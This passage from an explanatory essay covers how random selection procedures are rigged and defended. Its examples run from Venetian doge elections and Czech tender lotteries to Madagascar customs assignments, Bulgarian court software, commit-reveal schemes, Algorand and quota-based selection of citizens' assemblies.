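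The first two lots probably had a practical purpose. Thirty balls are much easier to mix in an urn than 480, so drawing thirty nobles and then nine of those was fairer than drawing nine directly from the whole council. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the length of the rest was partly theatre, in which each noble showed the others that he took the choice seriously and would accept the outcome. This is plausible, though a procedure that few people can follow is also harder for outsiders to check.

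The extra rounds may have helped the nobles find a compromise. In a simulation with many candidates, Mowbray and Gollmann gave each noble a random list of ten favourites and had each college choose the people whose lists were most like its own. They ran the election 10,000 times with the same lists, so that only the lots varied. In each of three such experiments, one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 times, although the candidates differed only slightly in popularity at the start. Increasing the number of rounds from six to eight helped the favourites considerably, but adding more changed little. Real nobles did not have random preferences, so this is weak evidence about Venice, but it shows how repeated voting can turn a slight lead into a large one.

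### A minority, bought or honest

In *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, the economist Maria Cristina Molinari (2018) studied a simpler form of the election, with one draw followed by one vote. She was interested in minorities that deserve protection, and asked how often a minority faction's candidate would win. Her formula starts from the same hypergeometric distribution. The minority wins if it holds at least t of the c seats and loses if it holds c − t or fewer. In between, neither side can decide alone, and she assumes that the minority wins with a probability equal to its share of the seats.

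She proves that a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the whole assembly, whatever the size of the college and the threshold. Raising the threshold brings the chance closer to that share, and requiring unanimity makes the two equal. This is because a random college is more likely to under-represent a small faction than to over-represent it, so a high threshold prevents the faction's defeat more often than its victory.

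Every feature that gives an outnumbered family a fair hearing gives the same hearing to bribed voters, because the formula does not distinguish between honest and bribed minorities. In Molinari's model, a briber who has bought 5 per cent of the pool wins 5 per cent of the time under unanimity, even though 46 per cent of twelve-member panels include at least one of his voters. The figures differ because she assumes that a divided panel bargains until it agrees and that a lone holdout seldom gets his way. In a criminal trial, however, a lone holdout gets much of what he wants by refusing to agree.

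Molinari does find one way in which lots discourage bribery. Suppose 100 people vote directly and a decision needs 80 of them. A minority of 20 can do nothing, but a minority of 21 can block the other side, and in her model its chance of winning jumps from zero to 21 per cent. Because one defector can make that difference, both sides have a strong reason to bribe one. When electors are chosen by lot, a faction's chance rises smoothly with its size, so there is less reason to bribe any single voter.

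The effect of panel size depends on the size of the minority and the voting threshold. A smaller college always helps a tiny minority, which might have too few members to matter in a large one. With a simple majority, it also helps a sizeable minority. But when the threshold was four fifths, her simulations gave large minorities a better chance in bigger colleges. A city that combines a large panel with a high threshold should therefore expect a well-organised third of the pool to get its way more often, or at least to win concessions.

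Venetian factions often had to bargain. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that once the smaller of two factions had 138 of the 480 voters, about 29 per cent, there was a better than even chance that in at least one college neither side would have the votes it needed. Either side could then have stalled the election indefinitely, but neither ever did. Bargaining among nobles who had to live together may have produced better doges than outright victories, but it also gave them a chance to trade favours, and neither model shows whether a compromise was fair or corrupt.

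### Foscari's ten ballots

The drawing of lots ended when the forty-one electors took their seats, and what happened afterwards decided the most disputed election in Venetian history. In April 1423 the favourite was the admiral Pietro Loredan. Francesco Foscari, an outsider, had the approval of 17 electors on the ninth ballot and 26 on the tenth, one more than he needed.

His opponents claimed that it was a trick. They said Foscari's supporters had spent the earlier ballots voting for a man nobody wanted, which frightened other electors into backing Foscari to keep that man out, and had then all switched to Foscari at once. The electors probably still considered one candidate at a time, which makes this bluff possible. *The Most Serene Republic of Venice*, an older account of the constitution, describes them drawing the candidates' names from a box, hearing objections to each man and voting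 yes or no until somebody reached twenty-five votes.

Venice later had the electors vote on all candidates at the same time. The economist Marji Lines has shown that when each elector can approve as many candidates as he likes and all the votes take place together, he can support his real favourite without improving the odds of someone he dislikes. A licensing panel choosing among several firms could easily vote the same way.

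The story of the trick may be unfair to Foscari. *The Likeness of Venice*, a review in *Reviews in History* of Dennis Romano's biography of Foscari, supports Romano's view that the controversy came largely from political quarrels later in Foscari's reign. An ordinary deal between two groups of electors could also explain the increase from 17 votes to 26.

Romano's suggestion that Foscari used his office to support his bid matters more for the design of lotteries. In 1416 Foscari had become one of the Procurators of St Mark, who acted as trustees for large sums of money and had wide discretion over them. He therefore had seven years in which he could help other nobles, and he didn't need to know which of them the lot would choose. The haulage firm would have to promise money to every employee, but Foscari could build up goodwill across the pool as part of his job, without an explicit offer.

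Foscari reigned for 34 years, longer than any other doge. The authorities tried his son Jacopo for bribery, corruption and treason. In 1457 the Council of Ten, the republic's security committee, forced Foscari to step down.

### Votes for sale

For lesser offices, Venice used lots earlier in the process and left more to open voting. Molinari notes that from 1273 the republic drew forty members of the Great Council by lot, drew nine of those forty, and let six of the nine choose a magistrate. Later, Venice typically drew lots only to pick the nominators, and the whole council voted on their nominees.

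Venetian nobles often bought votes. Lobbying for votes was called *broglio*, and by the early sixteenth century Venetians called poor nobles who sold theirs "Swiss", after the mercenaries. In 1517 the republic created two censors to stop the practice. Choosing nominators by lot had kept their names secret until the last moment, but everyone in the council voted, so the voters were known in advance. A candidate who lost votes in one election could also expect to face the same men at the next.

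It is harder to say how much money changed hands over the election of doges. The fifteenth-century restrictions on relatives and the later ones on electors suggest that the lots had not fully solved the problem. In 1538 the Council of Ten required the Great Council to approve each of the forty-one by majority. Da Mosto reports that in 1676 the Great Council refused to confirm Giovanni Sagredo's election because of fraud. So people were still finding ways to cheat four centuries after the reform, and a much larger body could still catch them. A vote of the whole council also gave rivals a chance to overturn a result they disliked, which is one reason to limit such a check to proven breaches of the rules.

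The republic also made the office less worth buying. A new doge swore to keep a written promise, which the nobles revised and generally tightened each time a doge died. Neither he nor his relatives could accept gifts, and he could not open official letters without his councillors, give ambassadors private audiences or own estates abroad. He paid some state expenses from his own pocket, and from 1501 inquisitors examined each dead doge's record for breaches. The office still had value, since the doge presided over every council and could propose laws in any of them. But these limits would have discouraged bribery under any method of election, so it is hard to credit the lots alone for whatever honesty there was.

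### Did the lots keep Venice stable?

Venice kept the same form of government for more than five hundred years while its neighbours went through coups, exiles and foreign rulers. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, argue that the way it elected the doge contributed to this stability. A candidate needed 25 votes out of 41, which fits a mathematical theorem about supermajorities. If voters' opinions are similar enough, no other candidate could have gathered 25 votes against the winner, so the losers had no obvious rival to unite behind. Mowbray and Gollmann, and also Molinari, suggest more cautiously that protecting minorities may have helped.

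Doges were less often succeeded by relatives after Venice introduced the lots in 1268, but Mowbray and Gollmann trace this change to the middle of the eleventh century, when the Venetians stopped letting a doge appoint a co-ruler who would succeed him. Of the 43 doges before 1268, seven directly followed a member of their own family, six of them sons of the previous doge. Of the 75 doges after 1268, only two did, both of them brothers of the previous doge. In the two centuries between the eleventh-century reform and the introduction of the lots, no doge was directly succeeded by a relative.

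The doges' average reign fell from about eleven years to about seven, perhaps because the nobles had begun to prefer older men who would not rule for long. The procedure may have made it easier to agree on such candidates, although none of its rules favoured older men.

The lots did not spread the office very widely either. The 75 doges shared 44 surnames, and 70 came from families that already sat in the Great Council in 1297, when it largely stopped admitting new ones. More than a third came from thirteen families. The draw took place within a group that had already agreed to keep power to itself, and that agreement probably did more for stability than the order of the ten rounds. Even so, Marin Falier, a doge chosen by this procedure, plotted to overthrow the republic in 1355, and the Council of Ten had him beheaded.

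Genoa, another maritime republic run by merchants, offers the closest comparison. In 1528 it adopted its own mixture of lots, nominations and votes by two-thirds majority to end the feud between its old nobility and the families that had come to power later. The reformers divided all noble families among 28 clans called *alberghi* and gave each clan nearly equal numbers in the councils. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, used the 1528 list of nobles to simulate the elections.

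The newer nobles only slightly outnumbered the old, but Molinari finds that they were almost certain to win a majority of the 400 seats in the great council. Giving the clans equal places lowered that chance only a little, to somewhat over 90 per cent. This is mostly because the council was so large. A faction with 55 per cent of a large pool wins a majority on a nine-member panel 62 per cent of the time, but in a council of 400 it does so more than 95 per cent of the time. A draw that large is very likely to deny a majority to a briber who has bought a third of the pool, but also to an honest group that is slightly outnumbered.

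The great council chose the doge and the governors, so its majority could have kept the old nobles out of both offices. Within a few years the Genoese were sharing the offices under an unwritten agreement, with new and old nobles taking turns as doge. The few breaches led to unrest. In 1547 they reduced the role of the lot, which also caused tension.

Genoa's procedure was different from Venice's and its factions were far more bitter, so its experience does not prove that Venice's lots were useless. Historians also point to Genoa's stronger clans, which made cooperation harder before anyone drew a name. But Genoa does show that rounds of lots and supermajorities were not enough to keep a divided republic at peace. The Genoese abolished the 28 clans in 1576, and the voting rules they introduced that year lasted until 1797, when Napoleon brought down both republics.

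## Making the draw hard to rig

Bagg thinks lotteries are so simple and open that people can hardly cheat at them. IRCAI's *Random Allocation of Judges System*, an entry in a catalogue of court technology, goes further and says that the Polish justice ministry's software for matching judges to cases guarantees impartiality "by removing any possibility of human interference".

Yet a lottery leaves the whole choice to one device or one person. If nine people choose a licensing officer by majority, a briber has to win over five of them. If the city draws the officer by lot, he needs to bribe only the person who shakes the box. He may also be harder to catch. Mowbray and Gollmann note that faults in carrying out a random procedure can be difficult to detect. An honest draw also sometimes gives an odd result, so Johann Zwicky of Glarus may simply have been lucky five times.

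### The boy at St Mark's

Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to rig the election of the doge was probably through whoever drew the lots. They say an appointed noble did this until 1328, although the chronicle of the 1268 election describes a child drawing lots for some of the electors. From 1328, the youngest member of the republic's inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica on election day, and the first boy he saw afterwards became the *balotino*, who drew the balls.

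The boy was presumably taken off the street because he would owe nothing to any faction. But everyone knew where and when the councillor would be looking, so a faction could have trained a boy to favour its members and sent him across the square at the right moment. Mowbray and Gollmann present this as a possibility and cite no election in which it happened. They suggest that several nobles should have chosen the meeting place together at the last minute, and that any noble should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased. The Athenians had a neater method, which was to draw lots for the men who would handle the jurors' tickets moments before the work began.

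### The Czech laptop

Czech law used to let a public body cut a long list of bidders by lot before it compared their offers. In Karlovy Vary, sixteen bidders wanted to build a sports hall, and the city planned to draw five. *Czech bidding lottery run by man with dark past* (Bártová, 2008) describes a film of the draw that thousands of people watched online. The man drawing the slips feels around in the drum for tens of seconds, pauses, and pulls out the name of a consortium that included the builder Syner. The consortium won the contract, worth a billion crowns.

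In a fair draw of five from sixteen, any given bidder has a 31 per cent chance of getting through, so the result alone would have raised no suspicion, but the film did. The Office for the Protection of Competition (ÚOHS) ruled that the city's tender had been rigged and fined the city half a million crowns, or 0.05 per cent of the contract's value, while the consortium kept building. The city had hired one company to organise the tender, and that company had hired another to hold the draw, which made it harder to say who was responsible. The organiser's agent had worked for a firm whose owner was then on trial, accused of steering a different contract to Syner in return for a bribe. The agent told Bártová that nobody at the draw had thought anything was odd.

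Other Czech towns used a computer, so there was no physical draw to film. In most of a later group of cases, the towns and agencies had hired one of two companies to run the draw on a laptop. ÚOHS's *Chairman of The Office upheld decisions in cases of manipulated electronic drawings* describes what an expert working for the police found on the laptop. The organiser could load a file with the identity numbers of the bidders who were to win. He could first run an honest demonstration in front of the bidders to show that the process was fair. The software deleted the file after the real draw.

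The office did not try to prove that anyone had used the file in a particular tender. It held that no draw on such a machine could be transparent, and that the public bodies had therefore broken procurement law. Its chairman lowered some of the fines to make similar cases match, and arrived at these:

| Who held the tender | Contract | Fine in crowns |
|---|---|---|
| Povodí Vltavy, a state river company | Enlarging the Vltava riverbed | 230,000 |
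| Povodí Vltavy | Flood protection at Svrčovec | 100,000 |
| Town of Šternberk | Work on two streets | 160,000 |
| Town of Kostelec nad Labem | Leisure centre | 100,000 |
| South Bohemian Region | Roads through Rapšach | 100,000 |
| Olomouc Region's road authority | Bridge at Střeň | 100,000 |
| Cítov | Renovating a social facility | 90,000 |
| Svijany | Sewers | 75,000 |

The fines total 955,000 crowns, all imposed on public bodies. These decisions did not punish the companies that had brought the laptop.

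A court in Brno took an even stricter view of a draw that used no computer. In 2009 the city of Přerov held a tender for a bridge worth over 100 million crowns, and cut the list of bidders by lot in front of a notary and the bidders' representatives. The competition office found nothing wrong. A losing bidder, Firesta, pointed out that somebody had prepared the cards beforehand, out of sight, and that the person drawing them had worn metal bracelets while reaching into a tall opaque container. The bracelets could have held magnets and the cards could have contained metal. According to Archiweb's *Court*, the judge held that this possibility was enough to make the draw illegal because nobody could rule it out, though he did not find that it had happened.

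From 1 April 2012, the Czech parliament banned public bodies from using lots to reduce the number of bidders. The ban removed the rigged lotteries, but an official who is supposed to shortlist bidders on merit can still be bribed to favour one of them, and this requires no rigged equipment.

### Who inspects the container

All of these draws had an audience that might have noticed rigging. In Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, a computer system ran the draw thousands of times a year, and the evidence of rigging came from statistics. The port supplied 78 per cent of the country's non-oil customs revenue, and customs supplied nearly half of all tax revenue. Importers hire brokers, who declare what is in each shipment and what it is worth. One of about sixteen inspectors then checks the declaration and decides how much tax is due.

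Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, studied every stage of this process using customs records from 2015 to 2018. Officially, the software gives each new declaration to whichever logged-in inspector has the fewest waiting. Quick inspectors therefore get more work, but which broker filed a declaration should not affect an inspector's chances of getting it. The port manager may reassign a declaration, for instance when an inspector is ill, and did so in 6 per cent of cases.

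People had a lot to gain from getting round the rule. Inspectors earned about 21 times Madagascar's average income per head and received a share of the fines they imposed, which should have made them strict. But in a survey only 6 per cent of them said that unethical conduct was punished, and only 23 per cent thought their colleagues acted with integrity.

Chalendard and colleagues compared each inspector's share of all declarations in a half-year with her share of each broker's declarations in the same period. They called the difference the excess interaction share, which should be close to zero under the official rule.

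Suppose an inspector handles 10 per cent of all declarations, and a broker files 100. She should get about ten of them. The binomial formula, which gave the odds for panels drawn from a large pool, also gives her chance of getting at least a certain number:

| Declarations she gets from the broker's 100 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 18 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 30 | about 1 in 40 million |

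An inspector who handles 30 of a broker's 100 declarations has an excess interaction share of 20 percentage points, and luck is not a sensible explanation. If she had handled three of only ten declarations, her share would also be 30 per cent, but that happens by chance 7 per cent of the time. The study therefore left out brokers who filed fewer than 50 declarations in a half-year.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Sixteen inspectors and 46 brokers, the average numbers at Toamasina, make 736 pairs, so a test with a 1 per cent error rate would flag about seven honest ones. The inspectors' exact speeds are unknown too. Chalendard and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 sets of plausible speeds, ran the assignment 10,000 times for each, and flagged a pair only if it stood out in at least 99 per cent of the sets.

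Pairs that met too often accounted for 10.3 per cent of declarations. A second method, which allowed for differences between working days and types of goods, gave 10.1 per cent. People at the port rigged the draw only where they had something to gain. The test flagged 0 per cent of shipments that paid no tax and 1 per cent of those from trusted traders, whom nobody inspected.

### What the favoured brokers got

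An unusual pairing doesn't prove a bribe, so the study also looked at what happened to the declarations. Those with a larger excess interaction share had higher tax rates, higher risk scores and lower declared prices for the same kinds of goods. An honest inspector should have looked at them more carefully. But when the excess share was ten percentage points higher, the inspector cleared the goods about 20 per cent faster, or some four hours sooner, and was 2.8 percentage points less likely to report fraud, compared with an average chance of 8 per cent.

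Inspectors might have gone easy on brokers they knew and trusted. Chalendard and colleagues tested this by controlling for the number of earlier dealings between each inspector and broker, and the results barely changed. They also controlled for busy months and for inspectors being better at checking some products than others.

If the favoured declarations had received normal treatment, they would have brought in 26 per cent more tax, and the port's total revenue would have been 3 per cent higher. Two inspectors accounted for 55 per cent of the loss in a typical half-year. They got the most valuable shipments, and another inspector complained to the researchers, "I never get the good declarations". Because of those shipments, the two collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, so a manager who ranked staff by revenue would have put them near the top.

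The software's first assignments were already skewed before the port manager changed any of them, which suggests that the IT department was involved. The manager's changes then made the skew worse. An outside auditor had noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, and that staff used the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal. The researchers never saw money change hands, but they infer that brokers paid for the inspector they wanted. When the researchers confronted the port manager, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

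The study acknowledges that the test cannot detect a deal that a broker makes with an inspector after a fair draw. If every inspector in the port took bribes, no broker would need to choose a particular one, so the assignments would look random and the test would find nothing. A random audit of cleared shipments might still catch these deals.

### Taking the draw away from customs

The head of customs acted on an early version of the findings. His administration punished some inspectors and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 it handed the assignment of declarations to GasyNet, a company that already analysed risks for customs. GasyNet used its own software to assign inspectors at random. Excess pairing immediately dropped almost to zero, and tax revenue per declaration rose.

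About four months later the old pairs came back. Customs IT staff had worked out how to switch off the automatic message that told GasyNet about a new declaration. Declarations that brokers registered while the message was off never entered GasyNet's draw, and customs staff could assign them as they liked. GasyNet discovered this by comparing its daily list with the list of shipments that had left the port. Over the year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2 per cent) had bypassed the draw.

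Some of the withheld declarations probably belonged to brokers who had registered at the wrong moment. But they went disproportionately to inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before the reform. When a broker's favoured inspector handled a withheld declaration, the state collected less than half of what it would have without the corruption. The researchers put the total loss for the year at 2.6 per cent of revenue, almost as much as before GasyNet took over, though they call these estimates crude. Among the declarations that GasyNet did assign, brokers and inspectors were hardly paired more often than chance would predict, and there was no sign of favours. The lottery itself was honest, but the valuable declarations were kept out of it. Customs eventually stopped the bypass by improving its IT systems.

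### Sofia City Court

Chalendard and colleagues cite a World Bank count of 162 countries that assign court cases at random to deter corruption. Many courts use software to do this. In Bulgaria, the system failed at the Sofia City Court in 2014, the year Corporate Commercial Bank, one of the country's largest, collapsed. The bank's insolvency case went to that court.

The Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the Bulgarian judiciary, ordered a check after people raised concerns about how the court had picked the judge. According to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, the court said internet problems had kept it from sending the council the record of the first selection. The check found failures in the system and no evidence of the internet problems. BILI, a Bulgarian legal institute, concluded in *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software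 is Possible* that someone could manipulate the program used there without leaving a trace.

The Bulgarian news site Bivol examined the results instead of the program, and found that one lay juror had been given 24 of 27 cases heard by a deputy chair of the court. Bivol calculated the odds against this as a number about fifty digits long. The exact odds depend on how many jurors were available, but even if the juror had had an even chance of getting each case, the odds of getting 24 or more out of 27 would be about 1 in 40,000. This effectively rules out a fair draw, but someone could have interfered for an innocent reason, such as a clerk who kept calling a juror who was always free. Bivol says that the council's own report confirmed its findings and that no disciplinary action followed.

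The court's leaders replied that an earlier check had found no specific irregularities, according to BTA's *Sofia City Court Leadership Issues Position on Judges' Letter*. But an audit in March 2013 had already identified specific shortcomings at the court. The European Commission complained in *On Progress in Bulgaria under the Co-operation and Verification Mechanism* (2015) that nobody had followed them up, and that outsiders had to raise the problems because the council had not found them. The scandals led to the dismissal of the court's management, according to the Commission's *Bulgaria* (2016).

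Replacing the software was also contentious. When the council began buying a new program, the justice minister objected that the people who had denied the problem would now be making the replacement (BTA's *Justice Minister Criticizes SJC for New Case Assignment Software Public Procurement*). In 2020 prosecutors opened an investigation into the centralised system that courts were using by then (Sofia City Prosecutor's Office, 2020). An audit had found many serious weaknesses, one of which let a user at one court allocate cases at another.

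Nobody outside the Polish justice ministry can do that kind of audit, because the ministry does not publish the source code of the software that allocates cases and supposedly excludes human interference. In one Warsaw case, the court's governing college took cases away from a judge, and the software then drew her replacement. A Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge who gets a case this way is lawfully appointed to it. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, Advocate General Spielmann's non-binding opinion of 19 March 2026 would allow software to allocate cases at random if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. It would not allow a rule that lets the college remove judges without set criteria or stated reasons. This seems right, because a fair draw of the second judge does not protect a litigant whose opponent has got the first one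 removed. The opinion leaves open whether a secret program can count as having safeguards.

### Lists, logs and glass bowls

The city that licenses waste sites needs a verifiable draw, one in which outsiders can check that nobody predicted or altered the result. It should start by giving every application a serial number on arrival and publishing the numbered list of officers before the draw. Anyone can then compare the applications received with those drawn, as GasyNet did, and spot a missing number the same day. The city should also record who was available and when each draw took place. Toamasina's software kept no record of which inspectors were logged in, so the researchers could not check directly whether each declaration had gone to the right person and had to look for patterns over half a year.

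For a few draws a month, the safest device is probably still a bowl of balls. The cases above suggest how to use it:

- Observers from opposing sides check the balls and put them into a transparent bowl themselves. In Přerov nobody had watched the cards being made.
- The person who draws has bare forearms, and the observers choose that person by lot at the last minute. Neither side can then train a *balotino*.
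- Nobody accepts a trial run as proof. The Czech laptop passed its trial run every time.
- Somebody films the draw.

Some courts already hold the draw in public. *Random Case Assignment* describes an American court rule that requires the clerk to assign cases "in public view" and lets the parties ask to attend. In Bulgaria, the judge to investigate the country's prosecutor general was drawn from 22 names in front of the media, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Judges and prosecutors to conduct checks and investigate one another*.

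Even an honest public draw can give a biased result if the lots are badly mixed. In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates on live television to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. Officials had put the capsules containing the dates into a box month by month and not mixed them enough. Of December's 31 dates, 26 received numbers low enough to be called up, compared with about 17 expected from a well-mixed draw.

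Bowls are also too slow for a port that handles about fifty declarations a day. An institution of that size needs software, and *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, a study of Brazil's Supreme Court, recommends that such software be statistically sound, fully auditable, open source, and secure in both its procedures and its cryptography. Publishing the code doesn't prove that the court's computer is running it, so a better design lets outsiders work out the result for themselves.

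### Adding up numbers from rivals

Mowbray and Gollmann mention that having several people each supply a random number can make a draw harder to rig. The numbers can be combined so that the result is random as long as any one of them is.

Suppose the city numbers its 200 employees from 0 to 199. The mayor's office, the haulage firm, a rival firm, a residents' group and a newspaper each pick a number in that range. The city adds the five numbers, divides by 200 and keeps the remainder. If they pick 37, 150, 88, 12 and 171, the total is 458, the remainder is 58, and employee 58 decides the application. If the newspaper picks at random, every employee has the same chance of being chosen, even if the other four have conspired. Each party can therefore rely on its own random pick, and the city does not have to find one person whom everybody trusts.

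The method fails if someone hears the other numbers before choosing. The other four add up to 308, so if the firm wants employee 5, it only has to choose 97.

One solution is to use numbers that nobody involved controls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, uses such numbers to choose the ten voting members of the committee that nominates its leaders. It publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names future public results, such as those of particular state lotteries. When the results come out, a published formula turns them into ten names, and anyone with a computer can repeat the calculation. The task force must fix both the list and the choice of lotteries beforehand. Otherwise, officials could try different versions until they liked the outcome.

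### Commit, then reveal

The five parties can also protect their numbers by fixing them before anyone reveals one. They use a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a long string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the text or find another text that produces it.

1. Each party picks a number and adds a long random password to it.
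2. Each party publishes the hash of the two together. This is its commitment.
3. When all five commitments are public, each party reveals its number and password.
4. Everyone checks that they produce the published hash, and then adds up the numbers.

There are only 200 possible numbers, so without the password the firm could hash them all and see which one matched the newspaper's commitment.

The weakness is in the third step. Whoever reveals last already knows the other four numbers and can work out the result before anyone else. If the firm reveals last and dislikes the result, it can claim that its computer has crashed. The city must then leave out the firm's number or start again, and either way the firm gets a second chance. If the firm has bribed 60 of the 200 employees, an honest draw picks one of them 30 per cent of the time. Being able to withhold its number raises the firm's chance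 to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. Three conspirators who reveal last can choose which of their numbers to withhold, which gives them eight possible results and roughly a 94 per cent chance that at least one suits them.

The city could take a deposit from each party and keep it if the party fails to reveal. But an extra 21 percentage points of chance at a 10 million licence is worth 2.1 million to the firm, so the deposit would have to be larger than that, which a residents' group couldn't afford.

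Cryptographers have found better ways to deal with a party that refuses to reveal its number. Each party can split its number into five pieces, one for each party, so that any three pieces are enough to rebuild it. Refusing to reveal is then pointless, because the others can recover the number. However, any three parties who conspire can read the other numbers early, perhaps in time to choose their own. Alternatively, the city can put the total through a calculation that takes an hour on even the fastest computer, and give everyone ten minutes to reveal. The last party then has to decide whether to withhold its number before it can know the result.

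### Drawn in private

All these methods reveal the name to everyone at once, including the briber. In 1999 the computer scientists Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan described a tool they called a verifiable random function, which can keep the name private for a while without letting anyone cheat.

Each person has a secret key and a matching public key. The function takes the secret key and a public number, called the seed, and produces an output and a proof. Nobody can predict the output without the secret key, but anyone can use the proof and the public key to check that it is correct. Each key gives only one valid output for each seed, so the holder can't keep trying until she gets one she likes.

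Micali later used this tool in Algorand, a blockchain, which is a shared record of payments that many computers maintain without a central operator. A committee has to approve each new block of payments, and an attacker who knew its members could bribe them or knock their computers offline. Algorand draws the committee like this:

1. Users register their public keys before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise they could generate thousands of keys and register a lucky one.
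2. When the seed becomes public, each user's computer runs the function privately.
3. If the output falls below a threshold, the user is on the committee. The threshold depends on how much of the currency the user holds, so nobody gains by splitting their money between many accounts.
4. Each member sends out one vote with the proof attached, and the other computers check the proof.
5. A new committee takes over for the next step.

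An attacker learns who the committee members are only when they vote, and by then their work is done. Members destroy the temporary key that signed the vote, so nobody can bribe or force them to sign a different vote later. A member who dislikes the result can refuse to vote, but this removes only one vote and doesn't change who else is on the committee. Whoever supplies the next seed may still influence it slightly by withholding a block, which is another reason to register keys early.

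The protection depends on drawing large committees. In *Algorand*, Gilad, Hemo and colleagues (2017) assume that honest users hold at least 80 per cent of the money. They use committees of about 2,000 for most steps and require more than 68.5 per cent to agree. They calculate that such a committee fails about five times in a billion.

The city could try the same method with its 200 employees. To get a panel of about nine, it would select everyone whose output falls in the lowest 4.5 per cent of the possible range. But each employee's result is independent, so the size of the panel would vary, and about one panel in twenty would have fewer than five members. The city could instead take the nine lowest outputs, but then all 200 employees would have to publish theirs before anyone knew who had been selected, which would end the secrecy. The members also could not meet to discuss the application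 without learning who the others were. The method therefore suits a single vote on a written file better than it suits a jury.

Keeping the panel secret also protects only members who don't want to be found. George Pape, the juror in the Gotti trial, was anonymous and offered his vote to the defence himself. A member of a private panel could do the same, and unlike Pape she could prove to a buyer that she had a vote to sell, using the same proof that convinces the other computers. In Algorand she would have seconds to find a buyer, but an employee who needed a week to read the haulage firm's application would have a week to find one.

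## Keeping those drawn from being steered: citizens' assemblies

Anyone who wants to influence a citizens' assembly usually has months to do it. The French climate convention met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Its members could not work in secret, because they had to question witnesses, argue with one another and write proposals together. Most of them knew little about climate policy, so they learned it from people the organisers had picked. Someone seeking influence can therefore try to get into an assembly, win over its members or become one of the people who teach them.

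### Who volunteers

Courts can order people to serve on a jury, but assemblies rely on volunteers. Organisers send out thousands of invitations at random, and most people decline. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses figures from a national assembly on nutrition in Germany, which needed about 20,000 letters. The organisers wanted to send them to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident an equal chance of getting one.

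The pool of volunteers who accept is not typical of the population. Graduates, for example, accept more often than others. Organisers therefore use stratified selection, in which the panel must meet quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

Only people who receive a letter can volunteer, so an interest group can't simply send its members. It can, however, urge them all to accept if invited. Suppose organisers send 20,000 letters and 5 per cent of people normally accept. If 2 per cent of the population supports a campaign, its supporters would receive about 400 of the letters. If all 400 accepted, they would make up 29 per cent of the volunteers, and a plain lottery would give them about 29 per cent of the seats. Quotas for age or region would hardly reduce that share, since the campaign probably has supporters in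 every category. A quota for opinions on the subject would reduce it, but only if the supporters stated their opinions honestly.

### Lying to get in

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-person panel on climate policy that must include two people who worry little about the climate, because a fifth of the population does. Only four of the 100 volunteers worry little. The other 96 compete for eight seats, so each has about an 8 per cent chance. If one of them claims to worry little, she becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 per cent. Anyone could guess that unworried people rarely volunteer, and nobody can check an opinion. Any selection method that fills the quotas from such a skewed pool creates this incentive.

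When there are several quotas, selection methods differ in how much a volunteer can gain by lying. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents Leximin, a method that aims to make volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. It raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Earlier software filled the seats one by one and left some volunteers with almost no chance. Under Leximin, the least favoured volunteer in each of ten real selections had between 26 and 65 per cent of the chance an equal lottery would have given. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used Leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

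A selection method that makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible can guarantee a seat to someone who lies. The following example is a simplified version of the proof by Flanigan, Liang and their colleagues. A panel of ten needs exactly five graduates and exactly five people who worry little about the climate. Of the volunteers, 80 per cent are worried graduates, 10 per cent are worried non-graduates and 10 per cent are unworried graduates. Since there are no unworried non-graduates, the five unworried seats must go to graduates. This fills all the graduate seats, so the worried graduates have no chance of being selected.

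Now one worried graduate claims to be an unworried non-graduate. Every panel that includes her has room for one worried graduate as well. Leximin raises the chances of the worried graduates by putting her on every panel. This is her chance of a seat under Leximin and two newer methods:

| Volunteers | Leximin | Goldilocks | Equal chance for every valid panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 89% | 98% |
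| 1,000 | 100% | 28% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 9% | 17% |

The example is extreme, because one honest volunteer of the missing type would reduce the liar's advantage. But it shows why a larger pool is a good defence under some methods and useless under others.

Goldilocks is the work of Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. It penalises very high chances as well as very low ones, by minimising

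(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

In seven of nine real selections, the highest and lowest chances of selection it gave people were both within 10 per cent of the best any method could have achieved. Leximin's highest chance was up to three and a half times as high as necessary.

### As random as the quotas allow

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose the method in the last column of the table, which gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. Drawing ten volunteers at random until a draw met every quota would achieve this, but it would take far too long in practice. Their software instead counts the valid panels and picks one at random. It found a panel in 78 of 86 real selections. All eight failures had at least eight quota categories.

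The argument for this method resembles Stone's case for lotteries. Many sets of panels can give volunteers the same individual chances, and Leximin's software picks a fairly small set for technical reasons. De Azevedo and Gölz would have the organiser decide only the quotas, which it has to defend anyway, and the software decide nothing. They add that an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe.

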